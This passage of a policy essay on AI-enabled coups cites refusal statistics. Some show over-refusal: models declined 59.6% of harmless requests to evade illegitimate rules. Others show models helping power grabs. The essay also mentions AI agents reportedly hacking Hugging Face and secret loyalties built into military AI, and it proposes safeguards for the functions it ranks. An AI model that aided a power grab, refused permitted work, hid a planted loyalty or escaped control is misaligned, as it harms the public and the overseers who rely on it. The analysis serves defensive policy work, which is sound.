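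Much of the refusal may be general caution. The models also refused 20.3% of control requests. These shifted nobody's power, but a careful assistant might decline them for other reasons, as with a request for a one-sided argument on a divisive subject. Models that refused more of one kind of request also tended to refuse more of the others. However, the number of people affected made a difference to refusals of power grabs but no detectable difference to refusals of control requests.

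A more worrying result for self-coups is that the user's existing power had little effect on refusals. Martorell and colleagues described users as newcomers, as established or as already dominant. They detected no effect within any of the three kinds of request, and only a small rise in refusals for more powerful users when they combined all three. A president who asks for more power is usually already dominant, and the history of self-coups suggests that this is when a refusal is most needed.

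The 23.6% figure could be too high or too low for a real attempt. The requests didn't mention illegal means, and models might refuse more often if they did. But when the researchers tested eight models with step-by-step reasoning turned on, refusals fell on average. The automated judge also counted partial help as help, even when it came with warnings.

A model that always obeys the rules has a different weakness, which is that it would not hide files as the officials in Algiers did, because they broke the rules by doing so. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The models gave usable advice in 24.6% of 19,430 trials. The rate was 32.9% when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate and 4.2% when the rule deserved to be followed. The models could distinguish these cases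 to some extent, but they usually declined to help even when the authority was illegitimate. Even when the advice posed no separate danger, they refused 59.6% of the time.

The two studies suggest that today's models would help a usurper more than they would help the people resisting him. The comparison is rough, because the power requests broke no rules and any partial help counted, while helping someone evade a rule always meant breaking one. Still, a model that treats whoever issued the latest rule as legitimate would do little to help a clerk who wants to disobey a junta.

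None of these experiments tests how a model running a real army's drones, a treasury's payments or a ministry's files responds to an unlawful order from a person with genuine legal authority. None includes a parliament or court that contradicts the order halfway through, as happened in Guatemala and South Korea. Armies and AI companies may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't rely on results they haven't seen.

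### What developers tell their models to do

Companies' rules differ on whom a model should obey when people disagree. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The draft would also forbid models to evade human oversight, carry out offensive cyber operations, or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026).

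Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training when it published the draft, so the code does not explain how Microsoft's current models respond to requests for help with a power grab. Microsoft planned to revise the code towards the end of 2026, after six weeks of public comment, and to use the new version to guide its models from 2027.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, presented the code as a response to AI escaping human control, and cited the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that had hacked the platform Hugging Face in July. A ban on resisting shutdown is well suited to that danger, but does much less against a human who usurps power. If a general seizes the ministry that runs the AI systems, a model that never resists correction will accept the general's corrections unless something else determines whose corrections it should accept.

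Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses this more directly, because its rule against illegitimate concentrations of power applies even to Anthropic. Martorell and colleagues note that, under OpenAI's rules, its models should not erode participation in civic life. These rules depend on the model recognising what is illegitimate, which it may fail to do.

A model could follow both kinds of rule by refusing to carry out an illegal order and not resisting shutdown. Many conscripts in Algiers did something similar by staying in their barracks. But they had a government in Paris that other forces still obeyed. Without such a government, machines that only refused to take part would help the plotters.

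### Substitution in December 2026

In the table, "high" means that AI or other software can do the work with almost nobody left who could refuse, "partial" means that it has removed some of the people who could refuse, and "low" means that most of them are still there. The ratings describe the most automated known uses, so many countries would score lower. They are judgements, and the last column shows the degree of confidence in each.

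| Work | What AI or other software does | Who can still refuse | Substitution | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing military targets | Finds and ranks targets quickly | Officers who approve strikes, often with little time | Partial | Medium |
| Flying armed drones | Strikes independently in a few conflicts | Pilots and their commanders | Low, probably rising | Medium |
| Holding a building or facing a crowd | Very little | Soldiers and police | Low | Medium |
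| Writing and translating propaganda | Nearly all of it, if the operators wish | The AI provider, if there is one | High | High |
| Getting a message believed | Helps to deceive editors | Editors, presenters and leaders whom people recognise | Low | Medium |
| Managing records | Helps to classify and search them | Records staff and lawyers | Low to partial | Low |
| Deciding individual cases | Can apply simple rules without staff | Officials elsewhere, and judges on appeal | Partial | Low |
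| Finding and arresting people | Searches faces and drafts reports | Police officers, especially for the arrest | Partial for finding, low for arresting | Medium |
| Making routine payments | Ordinary software does most of it | The people who run the systems | High, mostly without AI | Medium |
| Authorising new payments | Looks for fraud | Certifying officers and senior treasury or central bank staff | Low | Low |

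## Ranking the functions where human requirements matter most

A human requirement is most useful for functions that usurpers need, that people have sometimes refused to perform, and that AI could otherwise take over. The ranking below scores six functions from 0 to 3 on each of these points. The scores are judgements based on uneven evidence, and a careful reader could change many of them by one point. Only conclusions that would still hold after such changes are worth keeping.

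| Score | Need | Refusal | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takeovers hardly ever needed the function | Refusal evidently made no difference | AI can replace nobody who could refuse |
| 1 | Some needed it | Refusal hindered an attempt, or its effect is unknown | AI can replace a few of them |
| 2 | Most needed it | Refusal helped to stop at least one attempt, alongside other causes | AI can replace many of them |
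| 3 | Nearly all needed it | Refusal was a main reason why several attempts failed | AI can replace nearly all of them |

Seizing power covers the first week, and holding power covers everything after that. An unknown effect of refusal scores 1 rather than 0 because a lack of research doesn't prove that refusal doesn't matter. The substitution scores convert the previous section's ratings of low, partial and high to 1, 2 and 3. They can differ between the two phases because a usurper needs different work done in each.

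### Scores for seizing power

| Function | Need | Refusal | Substitution | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication among commanders | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Front-line armed units | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Public broadcasting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| General administration | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Police and prosecutors | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Treasury and central bank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

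Armed units get the highest score for need because soldiers take part in nearly every recorded coup, though most datasets make this true by definition. Even without tanks, it was the army that took power in Thailand in May 2014, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Refusal gets a 3 because soldiers or their commanders held back in Moscow in 1991, Peru in 2022 and Seoul in 2024. Substitution gets a 1 because machines are still bad at holding buildings and facing crowds.

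Known cases of refusal are a better basis for these scores than success rates would be. Albrecht and colleagues find that combat officers, who usually fail, led 36 of the 54 attempts between 2000 and 2017, but this doesn't establish that other soldiers' resistance stopped most of them. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models plotters who act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In that model, the success rate depends on how much risk plotters will accept, not on the regimes they attack.

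Communication among commanders also gets a 3 for need, because plotters have to reach the units they want to join them or stand aside. Refusal gets a 2 because in July 1944 a signals officer delayed the plotters' messages and General Fromm checked their story by telephone, although Hitler's survival mattered more to the plot's failure. The 2 for substitution is the least certain score in the table. Software already carries most military messages and AI can imitate a commander's voice, but there is little public evidence about how many people still check orders along the way.

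Some research suggests that communication deserves less weight. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that rival forces protect rulers mainly because some soldiers have reasons to resist, and less because plotters have trouble coordinating. Her later book examines 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* says that members of a presidential guard could expect a new regime to demote or disband them. Communication still matters, though, because guards have to learn that a coup is happening before they can resist it.

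Broadcasting gets a 2 for need. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says plotters must first create doubt about whether the government is in charge, then announce that they are. But Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge that plotters may get into a studio only if soldiers already regard the government as illegitimate, in which case the broadcast is partly a result of the soldiers' support. Refusal gets a 2, based on Berlin's radio director in 1944 and CNN Türk's staff in 2016. AI can write an announcement, but it can't make officers believe it, so substitution gets a 1.

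Officials matter less in the first week, but their refusal to cooperate helped defeat the Kapp Putsch and the revolt in Algiers. Zunes (2017) studies eight coups that popular resistance defeated, including Bolivia in 1978 and Burkina Faso in 2015, and four in which it failed. The cases are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them that resistance works two-thirds of the time. Crowds and strikers also did much of the resisting. Administration scores 2 for substitution because software already handles many individual decisions without staff.

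Police get a 1 for need because most coups by soldiers manage without them. They are also weak plotters. When Ecuador's police attempted a coup in 2010, the army rescued the president. The 2 for refusal is based on Peru in 2022, where the police refused to close Congress for President Castillo and then detained him. That score reflects almost no evidence about prosecutors, whom studies of coups rarely mention. Police get a 1 for substitution because officers still make the arrests.

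The treasury and central bank come last in this phase. The Reichsbank's refusal hindered Kapp but didn't stop him by itself, and South Korea's finance minister never had to choose. AI can look for fraud, but people still authorise new payments.

### Scores for holding power

| Function | Need | Refusal | Substitution | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General administration | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
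| Public broadcasting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Front-line armed units | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Treasury and central bank | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Police and prosecutors | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Communication among commanders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Administration moves to the top because nobody can govern for months without officials. Its score of 2 for refusal is generous, because the officials' strike in Petrograd failed. A military government in Ghana did give way after much of society stopped cooperating, but officials were only part of that wider refusal.

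Finance is just as necessary, but the best-documented refusal delayed the Bolsheviks' first payment by only about three weeks. Finance's substitution score rises from 1 to 2 because routine payments, which need almost no staff, matter more in this phase.

Broadcasting still scores 2 for refusal because Channel N helped bring down Fujimori when he was already weak. It also scores 2 for substitution, because AI can fill a regime's airtime after journalists walk out but can't stop an independent channel from showing a tape.

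Rulers who took power by force still need soldiers. Zhu finds that leaders installed by coups have significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than leaders who extended their own rule. This fits the idea that soldiers' support is harder to keep than a president's existing machinery, though the two groups of leaders differ in other ways. Guatemala's army abandoned Serrano a week after his decree, which falls on the border between the two phases.

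Policing gets a 2 for need because a junta can use soldiers as police. It gets a 1 for refusal because the effect of police refusing is unknown. Communication among commanders, which a settled ruler can usually take for granted, also gets a 1. Finding opponents is easier to automate than arresting them, which raises the substitution score for policing to 2.

### How firm the order is

Multiplying the scores assumes that all three conditions have to be present, because a rule achieves little if nobody needs the function or nobody would ever refuse. Adding them lets a high score on one condition make up for a low score on another. For seizing power, the top two functions tie under addition and the others stay in the same order. For holding power, administration comes first under both methods, but addition drops broadcasting from a clear second place to a three-way tie with armed units and finance.

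In the ranking for seizing power, armed units would overtake communication if any of communication's three scores fell by one. But changing a single score by one point would not bring another function into the top two, unless the change cut the substitution score for armed units to zero, which would make their total zero. The ranking for holding power is much less stable. For example, raising the treasury's refusal score from 1 to 2 would tie the treasury with administration.

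The next table shows the multiplied totals for seizing power, with need scores adjusted to fit each theory. If Luttwak is right that nearby force matters most and that a radio station is now of little use to plotters, communication and broadcasting each lose a point. If Singh is right, broadcasting gains a point and armed units lose one. If the consent theorists Sharp and Roberts are right, administration, police and finance each gain one. The last column keeps the original need scores and raises every substitution score by one.

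| Function | Original | Luttwak | Singh | Consent | More AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication among commanders | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Front-line armed units | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Public broadcasting | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| General administration | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Police and prosecutors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Treasury and central bank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Human requirements matter most for armed units if Luttwak is right, and equally for broadcasting if Singh is right. Under the consent theory, administration ranks close to armed units but still below them. Capozza would rank administration lower, because his model gives weight to arms, command and proximity, and none to additional people.

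Singh's theory changes the ranking for holding power little, because it concerns the first days of a coup. The consent theorists would raise only the police's need score, since administration and finance already have the maximum. The police would then tie with finance and armed units. Luttwak expects officials in many poor countries to obey whoever pays them. If administration's need score were lowered by a point for that reason, administration would tie with broadcasting.

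More automation affects armed units most. Raising every substitution score by one doubles their total for both seizing and holding power, because their substitution score starts at only 1. They then tie with communication for seizing power and with broadcasting for holding it. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would not show this effect, because every total would rise by the same amount.

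The change may not arrive everywhere in one step. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post written after Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from public release, argues that such models shrink the smallest group needed to cause targeted disruption. That disruption could cut commanders off from one another before machines can hold a street, though it isn't the same as control. Either way, armed forces have the most to gain from setting up a human requirement early, while soldiers still do the work and can insist on it.

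### Armed units: dividing command and suppliers

Forethought suggests two ways to keep one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Separate officers could each command a small group, so a general would have to give orders through them. Or a large group could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

Suppose four officers each have an even chance of going along with an illegal order. Under separate command, each controls a quarter of the machines. Under joint command, three of the four must approve any order.

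| Plotters need | Chance under separate command | Chance under joint command |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the machines | 94% | 31% |
| All the machines | 6% | 31% |

Small forces have often been enough for a coup when other units stood aside, so joint command looks better than separate command at preventing an attack. It is worse for defence, because plotters who detained two of the four officers would leave nobody able to order resistance, while under separate command any loyal officer could still act. One compromise would require joint approval for most uses of the machines inside the country, but let each officer act alone to defend parliament and the courts. The rule would have to specify that defending parliament includes letting its members in, since the police in Seoul could have said they closed the gates to protect it.

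De Bruin found that a presidential guard resists a coup partly because its members have jobs to lose. Machines have no such motive, so dividing automated forces among separate computer systems wouldn't reproduce the effect of counterbalancing. The separate forces would need human commanders whose careers don't all depend on the same person.

Those commanders must also be able to refuse in practice. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that having a "human in the loop" is too thin a safeguard, and lists four properties that a system should have:

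- People can reject its output without breaking the process.
- They can see which model, data and rules produced the output.
- Unclear or serious cases go automatically to more senior reviewers.
- The output can't trigger force or coercion by itself.

The third property needs care in a self-coup, because the most senior reviewer may be the person giving the illegal order. Serious cases should also go to someone outside that person's chain of command.

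The hardest objection to requiring human involvement is that militaries need speed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will see machines as faster and possibly cheaper than people, so a country that declines to use them may look irresponsible. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how AI changes the pace and place of human decisions as it moves from analysing information to directing operations. People may end up only approving choices that machines have in effect already made.

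The objection about delay is strong for missile defence, where seconds matter, but much weaker for sending troops to a parliament. A 40-minute delay like the one to the helicopters in Seoul would do little harm to most lawful missions. A human requirement could therefore cover the use of force inside the country, while other rules cover foreign battlefields.

Forethought tentatively goes further and suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing at a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection, but autonomous weapons could still fight foreign invaders. A ruler could exploit that exception by blaming unrest on foreign powers, as Niger's junta did after the mutiny of August 2026, so someone other than the ruler would have to decide whether the country was being invaded.

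Competition between countries makes such limits hard to keep. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces. The paper notes that sufficient human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of disobedience that such control allowed. If both sides insisted on human control and could check each other's systems, being slower would be less of a disadvantage, but neither side would be keen to allow those checks.

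Using several independent suppliers would protect against a secret loyalty that one of them had built in. Forethought adds that the suppliers must also use AI from different projects, or one project could still corrupt all the weapons. But if each supplier has a 5% chance of being corrupt, using four raises the chance that at least one is corrupt to about 19%, while the chance that all four are corrupt is less than one in 100,000. Using four suppliers is worthwhile only if the other three-quarters of the machines would resist a corrupt quarter, since a small force can win when the rest do nothing.

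Hacking is another reason for variety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack can disable a country's weapons or give the attacker control of them. One flaw could expose every machine that runs the same software. Forethought also wants each autonomous weapon to have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Separate forces would need separate switches, because plotters could use a single shared switch to disable every machine that might resist them.

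### Commanders: confirming an order by a separate route

General Fromm learned that Hitler was alive over a telephone line that the plotters didn't control. A modern version of that safeguard would let any commander who received an unusual domestic order confirm it with a named person outside the issuing office, over a system that office didn't run. The commander should be able to wait for an answer without committing an offence.

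The person who confirms an order shouldn't always be the head of state. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* uses data on leaders' fates in coups between 1950 and 2017 and finds that capturing the leader is associated with success. If only the president could confirm an order, plotters would have more reason to capture the president. In a self-coup, the president would confirm the illegal order. Requiring confirmation from several people in different places, at least one of whom owes the post to parliament or the courts, would reduce both problems.

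A second route would also help with orders that look harmless alone, such as the request for airspace in Seoul. If every request to move armed units in the capital had to include its purpose, and the people who confirm orders saw it, they could notice that a flight clearance, a list of phones and an order to close gates were part of the same plan.

Commanders would still need to know what their colleagues had heard. A confirmation system could notify all of them at once that an order was in dispute, which would partly serve the same function as a national broadcast in Singh's theory. Plotters would therefore want to control the system too, so no single office should be able to send such a notice.

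### Administration and finance: named officials for exceptional orders

Cost is the main objection to keeping people in routine administration. Suppose a ministry makes ten million routine decisions a year, and checking each one takes five minutes. The checks would take about 833,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 490 full-time employees. If the ministry instead had five officials each spend an hour on every exceptional order, 1,000 such orders would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees.

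The law should define which orders are exceptional, since whoever controlled the software could otherwise classify every order as routine. The list might include detaining a legislator or judge, closing a news outlet, postponing an election, and dismissing one of the officials who must approve such orders. It would also cover the most dangerous work of police and prosecutors without requiring several signatures for an ordinary arrest. Sharp and Jenkins devote an appendix to legislation and other preparations a government can make before a coup, and this list would fit among them.

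Having three people approve exceptional orders is cheaper and preserves a veto, but three people can't hold an effective strike. Officials in Petrograd could obstruct the Bolsheviks for months because only the officials knew how to do the ordinary work. A government that wants to preserve both the veto and the ability to strike would have to pay for enough trained staff to run essential offices by hand, and let them practise.

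Exceptional orders to the treasury and central bank are mostly for emergency spending and payments for a new purpose. Named officials from more than one institution could approve these, with deputies in case somebody is ill or under arrest. Orders to stop payments matter too. The note to South Korea's finance minister, for example, was an order to cut off the National Assembly's funding. Stopping payments to a legislature, a court or an election authority should therefore need as many approvals as starting new payments.

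Salaries and pensions should continue by default. This weakens a central bank's leverage over a usurper, since soldiers would still be paid, but it spares the public and removes an excuse for breaking into the vaults. A lawful government would need money within hours of an earthquake, so the rule could allow a limited sum at once and require approval for more.

### Which of Forethought's rules would help

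Forethought's candidate rules address particular paths to an AI-enabled coup. The last column matches these rules to the functions in this ranking, but the matches are inferences.

| Candidate rule | Path it addresses | Function it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| AI follows the law | All paths | All six |
| Several people share control of military AI | Flawed command | Armed units |
| AI refuses to help get round an AI project's security or insert secret loyalties | Secret loyalties | All six, before AI reaches them |
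| Military AI comes from several independent projects | Secret loyalties | Armed units |
| Defenders use powerful hacking abilities to secure critical systems first | Hacking | Commanders' communication and payments |
| Government bodies closely oversee AI weapons development | Hidden build-up of a new force | Armed units |
| Many people have access to AI for strategy and general intellectual work | All paths | Administration, and advice to commanders |
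| Government AI doesn't serve partisan interests | Conventional coups and backsliding | Administration, police and broadcasting |

Only the rule on sharing control makes a military order depend directly on several people's consent. The others mostly restrict what AI does or who supplies it, and none deals specifically with public money. They are still worth having, because requiring several people to approve an order achieves little if the machines secretly obey somebody else. Forethought therefore wants more than one person to review the code used to develop a model. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone can later check for tampering.

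A leader constrained by a rule may try to remove it. Forethought accepts this danger but gives three reasons for hope: a government can't on its own change a supplier's terms of service, other powerful people would lose from the change, and some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity appeared. The last is the most persuasive because it doesn't require the safeguard to survive a determined attack.

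The argument from contracts is weaker because a leader can look for a more compliant supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* favours making models replaceable so that a state keeps control of its own decisions. That sensibly protects the state against a company, but it would also let a president replace a model that refuses illegal orders with one that follows them. Changing the model or the approval rule should count as an exceptional order, with a public delay before it takes effect. This would not stop a leader with a friendly legislature and court, as Bukele has in El Salvador, but it would force him to act before the machines obeyed him and give opponents some warning.

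### Moving the attempt somewhere else

A safeguard can also push plotters towards an unguarded function. Suppose a plotter has three possible routes, with chances of success of 30%, 20% and 10%, and takes the best one. If a new rule cuts the first to 5%, the plotter switches to the second. The rule lowers the first route's chance of success by 25 percentage points, but the plotter's overall chance falls by only ten, from 30% to 20%. Cutting the second route to 5% as well would lower the overall chance by another ten points.

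This is a reason to protect several functions moderately before protecting one of them perfectly, and to prefer rules that cover more than one route, such as controls on how developers train models.

Protection can also create new plotters, as counterbalancing can when soldiers resent the rival forces. An army might resent outside officials who approve its orders as it does a presidential guard, though drawing some of them from its own ranks might help. Even a failed coup attempt can do lasting damage. De Bruin (2021) notes in *6+1 Questions* that rulers often use one to justify repression, as Erdoğan did after 2016 with purges, arrests and media closures. She adds that her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States, so its findings on counterbalancing may apply less to an established democracy or a self-coup.

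### When the same people block a lawful government

People who can refuse an illegal order can also obstruct a lawful one. In March 1920, nearly all of Germany's generals advised the elected government against fighting the soldiers who were about to overthrow it. In the Philippines in 2001, army commanders said they would no longer follow the orders of President Joseph Estrada, an elected and popular leader accused of corruption, and he lost office. The Institute for Advanced Study counts his removal as a coup in the older sense of the word, without formal military intervention.

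The number of approvals determines how often this happens. Suppose five officials each independently approve 95% of lawful orders and 50% of unlawful ones.

| Approvals needed | Lawful orders that go ahead | Unlawful orders that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 50% |

If 99 of every 100 exceptional orders are lawful, requiring all five officials to agree would block about 23 lawful orders for each unlawful one. Requiring four of the five to agree would block about three lawful orders for each unlawful one, and would still stop most unlawful orders. Governments would probably abandon the stricter rule after it blocked a few lawful orders, so requiring four approvals might give better protection over time.

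However, the officials may not act independently. Estrada's commanders acted together, and five generals with the same grievance would in effect have one vote. A group of civilians and soldiers chosen by different institutions would be safer.

Even a mixed group could abuse its position if machines always deferred to it. Forethought notes that people would ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the government and the legislature, but that AI trained to defer completely to a committee would obey it even if it made such a claim. An exceptional order should therefore require approval, but approval should never make an illegal order binding. A refusal could also be temporary, suspending the order for a day while parliament or a court decides, unless the order would stop them from meeting.
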